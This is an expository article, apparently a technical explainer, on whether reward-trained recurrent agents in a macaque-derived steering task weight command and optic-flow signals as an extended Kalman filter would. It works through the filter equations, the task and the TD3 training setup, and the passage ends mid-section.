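# Do trained agents estimate hidden states the way an extended Kalman filter does?

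## Hidden states, beliefs and the Kalman filter

A person crossing a dark hall can estimate how far they have come by counting their steps and multiplying by their stride length, or by judging their distance from a clock on the far wall by the loudness of its ticking. Strides vary, so the error in the first estimate grows with every step, and loudness is a poor guide to distance. A walker who wants to stop in the right place does best to combine the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy at the moment. Engineers have had an exact rule for this since 1960, called the Kalman filter, and they use a variant, the extended Kalman filter (EKF), when the equations of motion are not linear.

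Artificial agents face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour using only reward, such as a number the agent receives when it stops in the right place. The agent isn't told where it was or how noisy its sensors are. Does an agent trained this way weight its two sources of information as an EKF would? How could an outsider tell from its behaviour or its network? What would a match reveal about the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does from what it has observed? *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) reports the central experiment, which used a steering task that macaques had learned earlier.

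### Acting on part of the picture

A task is partially observable if the agent's inputs do not reveal the full state of the world. The usual formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, build it from sets of possible states, actions and observations, together with:

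- a distribution over starting states;
- a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation distribution O(o | s), the probability of observing o in state s;
- a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In the hall, the state is the walker's position, the action is a stride and the observation is the loudness of the clock.

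One loud tick is not enough to locate the walker, so a good policy has to use the history of all observations and actions so far. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) lists this problem as the curse of history. The solution is to compress the history into a belief, the probability distribution over the state of the world given everything observed and done so far.

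An agent can keep its belief current without going back over the past. Suppose it holds the belief b, takes action a and then observes o′. It first carries the belief forward through the dynamics:

predicted b(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over all the states the world might have been in (for continuous states it becomes an integral). The agent then multiplies the probability of each candidate state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales:

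new b(s′) = O(o′ | s′) · predicted b(s′) / C

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This two-step loop, predict and then correct, is recursive Bayesian estimation. Say that after a stride the walker puts probability 0.7 on having reached a carpet and 0.3 on still being short of it. The next footfall is soft, which happens nine times in ten on the carpet and three times in ten on the worn boards before it. The products are 0.63 and 0.09, and after rescaling the walker is 87.5% sure of the carpet.

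An agent can choose actions as well from its belief as from its whole history, because future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the present state (the Markov property). Two agents that reach the same belief by different routes therefore face the same odds under every plan, and the same action is best for both. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic.

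An agent trained on reward need not compute the belief. The exact update requires T and O, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start. Lambrechts and his co-authors note that even when both are known, the calculation is generally intractable if the state space is large or continuous. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) describe how agents can instead choose actions from any internal summary that they can update from the latest input, even if that summary isn't a probability distribution.

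The agent may also not need much of the belief. If only the distance to the door affects reward, carefully estimating how far the walker has drifted to the left does not increase reward. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a paper on the recurrent architecture RWKV, sketches a proof that an agent acting on only the reward-relevant part of a belief loses at most a bounded amount of value. Lambrechts and colleagues similarly found that their networks retained less information about irrelevant variables as training went on.

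Most rewards are also coarse. If an agent gets the same reward for stopping anywhere within a metre of the door, many different estimators, some with quite wrong weights, will lead to nearly the same reward. So Zhang and colleagues treat a Bayesian-like update as something their networks might develop, not something that reward training guarantees.

### Weighting two noisy sources

Take a single moment in the hall. Let x₁ be the position according to the step count, with error variance σ₁², and x₂ the position according to the clock, with error variance σ₂². Assume that each is right on average and that their errors are uncorrelated. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the best combination with nothing beyond basic calculus. If the two sources agree, the combined estimate ought to agree with them too, which forces the two weights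 to add up to one:

y = (1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₂

The error variance of y is then

V(α) = (1 − α)²σ₁² + α²σ₂²

Its derivative with respect to α is −2(1 − α)σ₁² + 2ασ₂². This is zero at

α = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and the second derivative is positive, so the variance is at its minimum there. Dividing top and bottom by σ₁²σ₂² makes the meaning plainer. Each source gets a weight proportional to 1/σ², its reliability. Substituting α back into V gives 1/V = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², so reliabilities simply add.

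The combined estimate is therefore more accurate than either source alone, and even a poor source should get some weight. If the step count has a standard deviation of 1 m and the clock has one of 2 m, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined standard deviation is 0.89 m, compared with 1 m for the step count alone.

The derivation used only variances, so the errors need not be Gaussian. When they are, Bayes' rule leads to the same answer. Multiplying two Gaussian densities adds their exponents,

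−(x − x₁)²/2σ₁² − (x − x₂)²/2σ₂²

and collecting the terms in x gives another Gaussian, with mean y and variance V exactly as above. Gaussian errors do buy one further guarantee, according to Pei and colleagues: no unbiased estimator of any kind, linear or nonlinear, has a smaller variance. With other error distributions a nonlinear estimator may do better.

A less obvious assumption is that both signals concern the same thing. If the ticking comes from a clock in the next room, averaging it in makes the estimate worse. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) reviews causal inference models, which add a probability that the two signals share a source.

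### The filter, one step at a time

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) deals with a state that keeps changing while the measurements come in. According to Cipra's article for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, that paper and a 1961 sequel with Richard Bucy helped put people on the Moon and guide commercial airliners. The correction step is the weighted average just derived. The tutorial *State Estimation* (2026) presents it as a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement.

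Predicting the agent's new position requires knowing what it has just done. An animal gets this information from an efference copy, a record of its own last motor command, and an artificial agent can receive its last action as an input. The estimate of the walker's position after the last correction is m, with variance V. The command should move the walker by u, but movement is imprecise and adds a variance W. A measurement z then arrives with error variance R. For example, a walker at an estimated 10 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, has just walked what should be 3 m. The position estimated from the clock is 14 m, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m.

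| Quantity | Formula | In the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted position | m⁻ = m + u | 10 + 3 = 13 m |
| Predicted variance | P = V + W | 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16 m² |
| Innovation | z − m⁻ | 14 − 13 = 1 m |
| Kalman gain | K = P/(P + R) | 0.16/(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2 |
| Corrected position | m⁻ + K(z − m⁻) | 13 + 0.2 × 1 = 13.2 m |
| Corrected variance | (1 − K)P | 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 m² |

The innovation is the observation minus the prediction, or the part of the measurement that the walker did not expect. The Kalman gain K is the fraction of the innovation that is added to the estimate. Here the step count is the more reliable source, so an innovation of 1 m moves the estimate by only 20 cm. With a louder clock, accurate to 0.2 m, R would be 0.04 and K would be 0.8, so the same innovation would move the estimate by 80 cm, to 13.8 m.

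The corrected variance feeds into the next prediction, so the gain changes even when the noise stays the same. If the walker repeats the same stretch with the same noise, K goes from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.26 and levels off at about 0.28. After that, a constant-gain filter, which keeps K fixed at 0.28 regardless of current uncertainty, gives the same estimates as the Kalman filter. Their estimates differ again as soon as the clock gets louder or the floor gets slippery, so a test that never changes the noise can easily miss the difference.

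Most problems have a state with several components, of which the sensors measure only some. The equations keep their shape, with vectors for the estimates and matrices for the variances:

m⁻ = F·m + B·u  and  P = F·V·Fᵀ + W

K = P·Hᵀ·(H·P·Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

new m = m⁻ + K·(z − H·m⁻)  and  new V = (I − K·H)·P

F describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes what the command does, and H picks out the components that the sensor measures. Pei and his co-authors give the example of a falling object with a sensor for its velocity but not its position. Their numbers give a first-step gain of 0.91 for velocity and 0.25 for position, so for every metre per second by which the velocity reading exceeds the prediction, the filter also moves the position estimate by a quarter of a metre. An object that is falling faster than expected has probably fallen further than expected, and the off-diagonal entries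 of P represent this correlation, which lets the filter track position without a position sensor.

### When the dynamics curve

Once the walker can turn, the equations stop being linear. Walking a distance d at heading θ changes the forward coordinate by d·cos θ and the sideways coordinate by d·sin θ, and no fixed matrix F does that. The EKF gets round this with a local approximation. It passes the current estimate through the true nonlinear dynamics f to get the predicted mean. To get the predicted variance, it replaces F with the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the current estimate, in effect treating the curve as a straight line near that point. It handles a nonlinear sensor function h the same way. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, compress the whole update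 into one line:

b(t+1) = f(b(t), u(t), 0) + K(t)·(y(t) − h(b(t), 0))

Here b is just the mean of a Gaussian belief, y is the observation, and the zeros stand for noise at its average value.

Linearising works when the belief is narrow enough that the dynamics are nearly linear across it. If an agent walks 10 m in what it believes is a straight line ahead, and its heading error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10°, its average forward progress is 9.85 m, close to the EKF's prediction of 10 m. If the standard deviation is 60°, the average is only 5.8 m, but the EKF still predicts 10 m. The EKF also adds no forward uncertainty for the heading error, because forward progress depends on the cosine of that error, and the cosine has zero slope at zero. This makes the filter overconfident, which lowers its gain and slows its recovery.

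The EKF also poorly represents a belief with two separate peaks ("I am at this door or at that one"), since it can only use a single Gaussian. Pei and colleagues call the method heuristic but say it performs well in navigation systems and GPS. For strongly nonlinear systems, they point to the unscented Kalman filter, which passes a set of sample points through the true function instead of linearising it. An agent that departs from an EKF is therefore not always making a mistake, because a better estimator would also depart from it where the linearisation is bad.

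### The same form as a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes its inputs one time step at a time and carries a vector of activity, its hidden state h, from each step to the next. (The hidden state is inside the network; the state of the world is what the agent cannot fully see.) With the current observation o(t) and the last action a(t−1) as inputs, the update is

h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1))

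and training determines f. Lambrechts and his co-authors set this beside the belief update, in which b(t) is likewise a function of b(t−1), a(t−1) and o(t). The old summary, the last action and the new observation go in, and a new summary comes out. A network of this kind therefore has the right inputs and the right sort of memory to act as a filter.

The resemblance establishes no more than that, because many other computations take the same inputs. A network could count steps and ignore the clock, which is equivalent to K = 0. It could copy the latest reading and discard everything else, which is equivalent to K = 1. A constant-gain filter also fits the form, as does a network that tracks elapsed time and replays a memorised sequence of moves. Under training conditions, any of these might reach the door often enough to look competent. Telling them apart requires disturbing one source and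 measuring how far the agent's estimate shifts in response. If the clock appears a metre further away than it should, an agent with gain K shifts its estimate by K metres.

Psychologists had already run that kind of test on people. Ernst (2006) explains that having several senses for one property helps because one sense can stand in when another fails, and because the combined estimate can be more reliable than either alone. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had four people judge the height of a ridge that they could see and feel at the same time. The ridge averaged 55 mm in height, and the apparatus could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm without anyone noticing. Ernst and Banks also added varying amounts of noise to the visual display. They had already measured the precision of each sense separately, so they could use the inverse-variance rule to predict the weights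 without fitting any parameters. Based on their average thresholds, the predicted weight for vision was about 0.82 on a clean display and about 0.15 on the noisiest one. The weights implied by people's judgements were close to the predictions, and Ghosh and Butler cite the study as showing that adults combine cues in a statistically optimal way.

The level of visual noise changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have reset their weights within the one second that each ridge was present. Ernst and Banks suggested that the brain might get these weights right without calculating a variance. A noisier image might spread activity over more neurons, and multiplying that broad response by a sharper one from touch would pull the peak toward the touch estimate.

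## The steering task and the filter that solves it

Ernst and Banks had to measure how precise each person's sight and touch were before predicting any weights. Zhang and colleagues set the noise in their steering task themselves, so the right weights follow from the task's equations. With their default settings, an EKF gives the agent's observations of its own motion a weight of 0.8 at every step of every trial. This makes the agents easy to check but limits what a match with an EKF can show.

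### Steering to a target that has vanished

The task comes from neuroscience. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, trained three macaques to steer across a virtual plain with a joystick. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, refer to the task as "catching fireflies", because the target blinks briefly and disappears. In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, a disc appears on the ground 100 to 400 cm away, within 35° of straight ahead, and vanishes after 300 ms. The joystick controls forward speed, up to 200 cm/s, and turning speed, up to 90°/s. An animal that stops within 65 cm of the disc's centre gets a drop of juice. (The macaque papers give the radius as 60 cm. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues chose it so that the animals would earn juice on about two-thirds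 of trials.)

Small triangles cover the plain. Each lasts about 250 ms and then reappears at a random location, so none can serve as a landmark. The triangles drift across the screen as the animal moves, and this drift, called optic flow, indicates how fast the animal is travelling and turning. The animal can therefore sense its velocity but not its position. To work out where it is relative to the vanished disc, it has to add up its velocities over time, which is called path integration.

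The macaques seemed to keep a running estimate of this kind. When Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues recorded their eye movements, the animals' gaze tended to follow the spot where the invisible target should be. On an index where 1 means looking exactly at that spot throughout, the animals averaged 0.73 in the first half-second and 0.35 in the last. Animals and people who followed the spot more closely with their eyes also stopped more accurately.

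The estimate was far from perfect. In Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023), *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, the animals earned juice on 61.5% of trials and missed the target's centre by 41 cm on average. They were more accurate on the tenth of trials where the target stayed visible, so clumsy joystick handling can't explain all of their error.

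An animal could also ignore the optic flow and work out its movements from its joystick inputs alone. Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested for this in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (2022) by pushing subjects off course, changing the joystick's effect and thinning out the triangles. They concluded that both macaques and humans relied heavily on flow. An artificial agent has the same two sources of information, and the task doesn't force it to use both.

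### The agents' version

The agents have no screen. Zhang and colleagues replace the virtual plain with a short list of numbers, which changes every 0.1 s. The state of the world has seven components: the agent's coordinates x and y, its heading θ, its forward speed v, its turning speed ω, and the target's two coordinates. An action consists of two joystick settings, a_v and a_ω, each between −1 and 1. With Δt = 0.1 s, one step of the world is

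x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)·cos θ(t)·Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t)·sin θ(t)·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ω(t)·Δt

v(t+1) = 200·a_v(t) + η_v

ω(t+1) = 90·a_ω(t) + η_ω

and the target stays where it is. The factors 200 cm/s and 90°/s are the joystick gain G, which turns a command into a speed. (It has nothing to do with the Kalman gain.) The η terms are Gaussian errors, drawn afresh at every step.

The old velocity doesn't appear in the last two lines. Pushing the joystick halfway forward produces about 100 cm/s, whether the agent was moving fast or standing still a moment before. Alefantis and colleagues write the same rule for the macaques with an extra term for inertia, which they set to zero. Zhang builds the environment the same way in *Tutorial 3*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson based on the 2024 study.

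At each step the agent receives noisy readings of its two velocities:

o_v = v + ζ_v  and  o_ω = ω + ζ_ω

The agent also receives its last action, an efference copy. For the first 0.3 s, it receives the target's coordinates too, without noise. These coordinates are measured from the starting point, so they stay fixed as the agent moves and give no information about how far it has gone.

By default, the prediction noise σa is 0.2G, or 40 cm/s for forward speed and 18°/s for turning. The observation noise σo is 0.1G, or 20 cm/s and 9°/s. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the reliability, so the flow reading is four times as reliable as the command. These figures do not describe macaques. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the brain's observations relate to the true state in this task, and they use a simple substitute. In the animal version, experimenters can make the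 flow more or less informative by changing the number of triangles. The 2024 macaque study *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* varied their density 50-fold from trial to trial. In the agents' default task, both noise levels are fixed.

A trial ends when the agent stops, or after 3.4 s. To count as stopping, the agent must first push at least one joystick setting beyond 0.1 in size and then bring both back below it. It earns a reward of 10 if it is then within 65 cm of the target. (A smaller reward for near misses helps it along early in training.)

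### The filter, line by line

The EKF for this task removes the target from the state by measuring position relative to it. That leaves five components: x, y, θ, v and ω. The agent begins at the origin, facing forward and at rest, so the filter starts with an almost perfect estimate, with initial variances of 10⁻⁸.

The filter predicts the new mean by applying the five equations above, without the noise, to its old estimate and the last action. The predicted forward speed is therefore 200·a_v, and the predicted turning speed is 90·a_ω.

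To predict the covariance, it calculates

P⁻ = A·P·Aᵀ + Σa

where Σa contains the prediction noise, σa², in the two velocity entries and zeros elsewhere. A is the matrix of partial derivatives, which shows how a small change in each old component would affect each new one (with angles in radians):

| | old x | old y | old θ | old v | old ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new x | 1 | 0 | −v·sin θ·Δt | cos θ·Δt | 0 |
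| new y | 0 | 1 | v·cos θ·Δt | sin θ·Δt | 0 |
| new θ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Δt |
| new v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| new ω | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter then corrects its prediction with the flow readings, using the standard matrix formulas. In these formulas, H selects the two velocities, and the observation-noise matrix R contains σo² for each.

The bottom two rows of A are zero because the new velocities depend on nothing in the old state. When the filter multiplies P by A on one side and Aᵀ on the other, those zeros wipe out everything in the velocity rows and columns. Only the noise that Σa adds is left there. So the predicted variance of each velocity is exactly σa², however uncertain the filter was a moment earlier, and the errors in the predicted velocities are uncorrelated with each other and with the errors in position and heading. The gain for each velocity is then

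K = σa²/(σa² + σo²) = 0.04G²/(0.04G² + 0.01G²) = 0.8

G² cancels, so the gain K is 0.8 for both forward speed and turning. Swapping the two noise levels gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues state that, in general, K in this task depends only on the two noise levels.

The gain for the walker in the hall took several steps to settle. In the steering task, the gain is at its final value from the first noisy step because uncertainty about velocity doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

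Suppose the agent has pushed the joystick three-quarters of the way forward, so that the command predicts 150 cm/s, and the flow reads 180 cm/s. The innovation is 30 cm/s, and the filter's estimate is

150 + 0.8 × 30 = 174 cm/s

The standard deviation of the combined estimate's error is √(0.2 × 40²), or about 18 cm/s. It would be 40 cm/s with the command alone and 20 cm/s with the flow alone. If the noise levels were swapped, the same two signals would give an estimate of 156 cm/s.

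### What is left of the EKF

All the other entries of K are zero. For Pei and colleagues' falling object, a surprising velocity reading also shifted the position estimate. In the steering task, the reading at time t can't correct the position estimate at time t, because earlier velocities have already determined that position. The reading affects the position estimate one step later, through the estimated speed.

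Writing out the filter with its numbers filled in gives the following, which is a calculation from the published equations:

v̂(t) = 0.2 × 200·a_v(t−1) + 0.8·o_v(t)

ω̂(t) = 0.2 × 90·a_ω(t−1) + 0.8·o_ω(t)

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + ω̂(t)·Δt

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + v̂(t)·cos θ̂(t)·Δt

with the same line for ŷ, using the sine. (The hats mark estimates.) There are no variances left in these equations. The filter takes a fixed weighted average of command and flow, and adds up the results along the estimated heading.

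The filter still calculates variances. Its uncertainty about position grows as the agent travels, since each step adds some error and no observation of position corrects it. But this uncertainty has no effect on the estimate, because the task has no landmarks. If the agent came across one, the weight the filter gave to its accumulated position would depend on how far the agent had travelled. Zhang and colleagues' EKF agent, which has this filter in place of a recurrent network, passes both the mean and the covariance to the networks that choose its actions. Growing uncertainty could therefore still change how that agent steers.

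The linearisation also doesn't affect the estimate, because the matrix A appears only in the covariance calculation. Uncertainty about heading still biases the predicted position slightly, but the bias is less than half a centimetre for an agent that drives straight ahead at full speed for two seconds, covering about 400 cm. Kwon and colleagues used an EKF to model beliefs in the same task. They also tried particle filters, which represent a belief by many samples and need no Gaussian assumption, and found the EKF's approximation reasonable.

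So resembling an EKF in this task means learning the right fixed weight for each of the two velocities and adding up the estimates correctly. Adding them up is not trivial, since it involves multiplying a speed by the cosine of a heading that the agent must also track. But a constant-gain filter with weights of 0.8 is indistinguishable from the EKF here, so a network could match the EKF's estimates at every step without representing its own uncertainty. To find out whether a network adjusts its weights as an EKF can, experimenters need a task in which the best weights change.

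Inertia alone would make the filter's gain change. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) gave people a version of the task in which part of the current velocity carries over to the next step. An EKF for that version would also carry over its uncertainty about velocity, so its gain would depend on earlier steps.

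### How much the right weight is worth

The reward zone is wide compared with the errors that even a badly weighted filter makes. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimation error for four weights under the default noise, again calculated from the published equations. The last two columns are for an agent that has driven straight ahead at full speed for two seconds, about the time it takes to reach the farthest target.

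| Weight on flow | Error in speed | Error in distance travelled | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (command only) | 40 cm/s | 18 cm | 31 cm |
| 0.2 | 32 cm/s | 14 cm | 25 cm |
| 0.8 | 18 cm/s | 8 cm | 14 cm |
| 1 (flow only) | 20 cm/s | 9 cm | 16 cm |

The sideways errors are larger because an early mistake about heading affects every later step. Even so, an agent that ignored the flow and aimed for the centre of the zone would miss the farthest targets only about one time in twenty, and one that ignored its own commands would almost never miss. Any weight on the flow between 0.6 and 1 keeps the speed error at 20 cm/s or less.

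High reward in the ordinary task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the right weights. The weights matter more when an agent saves time by stopping near the edge of the zone, where it has less room for error. They also matter more when the noise is greater than in training, the condition Zhang and colleagues used in their tests.

### What the filter is given and the network has to learn

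The EKF's designers supply the equations of motion, the joystick gain, both noise levels and the starting state, whereas a recurrent network gets only its inputs and, during training, the reward. The network has to learn that a full push of the joystick corresponds to 200 cm/s, that speed doesn't persist from one step to the next, and how turning changes the effect of moving forward. To match the filter on a straight path, it must in effect add to its estimated distance at each step 4 cm for a full push of the joystick and 0.08 cm for every cm/s of flow. In the example above, that comes to 3 + 14.4 = 17.4 cm.

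Knowing the dynamics helps, as people's steering errors without that knowledge show. Stavropoulos and colleagues varied the inertia from trial to trial without telling their 15 participants how the joystick would respond. Participants tended to travel farther when the inertia was greater. A model in which they misjudged the inertia, but otherwise steered to where they thought the target was, accounted for these errors.

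The noise levels are harder still to learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that during training a network could infer them from its inputs, the commands and the flow readings. But by their own equations the inputs can't be enough. Noise appears in them only as the difference between the flow reading and the speed that the command should have produced, which is η + ζ. For forward speed, the variance of this difference is 40² + 20² = 2,000 cm²/s², and swapping the two noise levels doesn't change it. Because the errors are Gaussian and independent from step to step, a given sequence of commands and readings is equally likely in both cases, yet the right weight on the flow is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other.

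The agent does end up in different places in the two cases. If the command is noisier, an unexpectedly high flow reading usually means that the agent has moved farther than it intended. If the flow is noisier, the reading is usually wrong. The agent never observes its position, so it can learn which case it is in only from whether it gets the reward when it stops.

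## How reward training produces an estimate

An agent may take 20 steps in a trial but receives only one reward, at the end. Training has to use that reward to correct how the network handled every flow reading and command during the trial. Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of network for this, an actor that steers and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will lead to.

### Why predicting reward requires tracking position

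At each step, the actor turns the agent's inputs into two joystick settings. The critic takes the same inputs plus the action the actor just chose, and outputs Q, its estimate of the discounted reward from then until the end of the trial. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, so a reward of 10 that arrives 20 steps later counts for 10 × 0.97²⁰, or about 5.4.

An agent that stops within 65 cm of the target receives a reward of 10. If it stops just outside that zone, the near-miss reward is about 3.2, and at 100 cm it is 0.7 (calculated from the published formula). The latest flow reading and the last command can be identical in all three cases. A critic that responds only to those inputs gives the same Q in all three, so it is wrong in at least two. It can do better only if its hidden state depends on the agent's position relative to the target. The network doesn't need a separate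 training signal for position, because tracking position makes its reward predictions more accurate.

Training puts a similar but weaker pressure on how the network weights its two sources. A critic that relies too much on the noisier source estimates distances less accurately, so it more often predicts a reward that doesn't come. The reward zone is wide enough that most of these errors don't change whether the agent is rewarded, but they matter more when an agent stops near the edge of the zone to save time. At full speed, stopping there instead of at the centre saves about 0.3 s, which makes the reward worth about 10% more.

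### Learning from the next estimate

A critic could learn by waiting for the end of each trial and comparing its estimates with the reward that came. Zhang and colleagues instead compare each estimate with the one that follows it. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

|r(t) + γ·Q(t+1) − Q(t)|

Here r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, 0.97. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 at one step and 7 at the next, with no reward in between. The target for the earlier estimate is 0.97 × 7 = 6.79, so the TD error is 0.79, and training raises the earlier estimate. At the last step of a trial there is no next estimate, so the target is just the reward. Accurate values therefore appear first at the ends of trials and spread backwards.

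The actor learns from the critic's Q rather than directly from the reward. The algorithm calculates how Q would change if each joystick setting changed slightly, then adjusts the actor's parameters to produce actions with a higher Q. *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on controlling dynamical systems, describes how critic errors can pass into the actor's policy and often lead to overestimated values and unstable learning.

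The specific algorithm is the twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, or TD3, which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced to limit this damage. It has several safeguards:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the target, which counteracts overestimation.
- It calculates targets with copies of the networks that change slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each update moves the copies 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.
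- It adds a little noise to the action used in the target, so that a narrow spike in Q has less effect.
- It updates the actor less often than the critics, here half as often.

The actor and both critics have separate memories, so each has to develop its own estimate of the state of the world. After training, only the actor's estimate affects behaviour, but the critics have shaped it.

### Sending the error back through time

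An error at step 20 may be due to how the network handled a flow reading at step 5. Backpropagation through time traces this by treating the recurrent network as a long chain, with one copy of the network for each step. The chain rule gives the effect of the hidden state at step 5 on the one at step 20:

∂h(20)/∂h(5) = ∂h(20)/∂h(19) × ∂h(19)/∂h(18) × … × ∂h(6)/∂h(5)

If each of these 15 factors were 0.8, their product would be 0.035 and the early step would hardly learn anything, which is the vanishing gradient problem. If each were 1.2, the product would be 15 and a small error would cause a very large correction, which is the exploding gradient problem.

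Zhang and colleagues therefore use long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell c, which changes mainly by addition:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

The network calculates a candidate input g and two gates between 0 and 1, where f sets how much of the cell's value to keep and i sets how much of g to add. When f is close to 1, the error passes back almost unchanged, and the cell holds the running sum that path integration needs. For example, a cell could add the estimated forward movement to its total at each step. When Zhang and colleagues tried recurrent networks without gates, training failed most of the time.

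The hidden state depends on everything since the start of a trial, so the algorithm stores whole trials, up to 100,000 of them, and learns from batches of 16 trials of equal length. It also stores a left-right mirror image of every trial.

### What the two designs enforce

In the holistic design, a single LSTM with 220 units does all the processing before a final layer converts its output into an action or a value. In the modular design, an LSTM with 128 units feeds a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without memory, with two layers of 300 units. The holistic critic's LSTM receives the current action along with all the other inputs, whereas in the modular critic only the MLP receives it.

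Based on the layer sizes in Zhang's tutorial, the holistic actor has about 201,000 parameters and the modular actor about 199,000. But only about 70,000 of the modular actor's parameters are in its LSTM, so a larger memory can't explain any advantage the modular actor has in tracking position.

The MLP keeps no information from one step to the next, so the running estimate has to be held in the LSTM. In the modular critic, the LSTM also does not receive the current action, so only the MLP can calculate Q accurately.

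Neither restriction determines what the estimate looks like. The training objective contains no term for EKF-like weights, position in centimetres or anything else about the hidden state. The modular actor's LSTM may also compute part of the action, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no straightforward way to prevent this. Similarly, the modular critic's LSTM could compute how promising a situation is in general, with the MLP then adjusting for the action.

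The holistic networks are even less constrained, and they could learn the same solution. But a holistic critic has to learn that the agent's current position doesn't depend on the action it is about to take. The modular critic's architecture rules out that dependence in its LSTM.

### The training schedule

Zhang and colleagues split training into three phases, at the points where an agent reached 20% and 80% accuracy on 300 validation trials. They added random noise to the actor's joystick settings (except when it was trying to stop) so that the agent would try different movements.

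| Phase | Accuracy | Noise in the flow readings | Exploration noise (standard deviation) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 20% | None | 0.8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 20% to 80% | Full | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | Above 80% | Full | 0.4 | 0.00005 |

Agents began training without noise in the flow readings, so the best weight on the flow was 1 and they could ignore their own commands. An agent that kept this weight for the rest of training would end up fairly close to the EKF's 0.8 by accident. This can't fully explain the modular agent's weighting, because that agent came to rely more on its commands when the noise levels were swapped.

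Training continued for 10,000 trials after phase 1 by default, and for 100,000 in extended training. Zhang and colleagues repeated each training run with eight random seeds, which set the initial parameters and all the noise. According to Zhang's tutorial, reinforcement learning results can vary so much with the seed that a single run supports no conclusions. Zhang and colleagues saved each agent's parameters every 500 trials and tested the version with the highest reward rate.

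### Similar accuracy, different efficiency

Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations of holistic and modular actors and critics, and all four learned to stop accurately. Those with modular critics reached near-perfect accuracy sooner and varied less between seeds. In the tutorial's comparison on 1,000 targets, the agent with both networks modular and the agent with both holistic earned rewards on a similar fraction of trials, but the holistic agent took longer.

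The difference is clearer in the reward rate, the number of rewarded trials per second. Agents with modular critics had much higher reward rates, and their paths were shorter and less curved. Their paths differed from one macaque's by about as much as the two macaques' paths differed from each other. These agents also tended to stop nearer the edge of the reward zone, which discounting encourages.

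Modular critics' TD errors fell faster and ended up much lower. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that these critics estimated value more accurately and so trained their actors better. But a low TD error can be misleading. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed this for the Bellman error, which is the average TD error for a given state and action. If a critic overestimates every value by the same amount, most of the error cancels when the algorithm subtracts one estimate from the next. In the paper's experiments, critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than other critics but less accurate values.

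In the steering task, the reward at the end of each trial limits how long a constant bias in the critic's estimates can survive, but the bias could easily go unnoticed in a TD error averaged over steps. Suppose the estimates are all 1 too high throughout a 20-step trial. Ignoring noise in the world, the TD error is 0.03 at each of the first 19 steps and 1 at the last, where the target is the actual reward, so the average is about 0.08. If the estimates were instead randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, they would be just as far off, but the average would be about 1.

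Zhang and colleagues also write that a perfect critic would have no TD error, but this is true only if chance plays no part. In their task, noise moves the agent unpredictably, so even a perfect critic's estimates would go up and down during a trial. For these reasons, the reward rate is better evidence than the TD error is that modular critics were more useful. A direct check of the critics' accuracy would compare Q with the discounted reward agents go on to earn, averaged over many simulated trials.

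### A good estimate with a poor teacher

Zhang and colleagues tested whether holistic critics harmed steering only by causing actors to estimate position badly. They built a "holistic EKF" agent by replacing the actor's LSTM with an EKF and keeping the MLP that turns the estimate into an action. They then trained this actor with a holistic critic.

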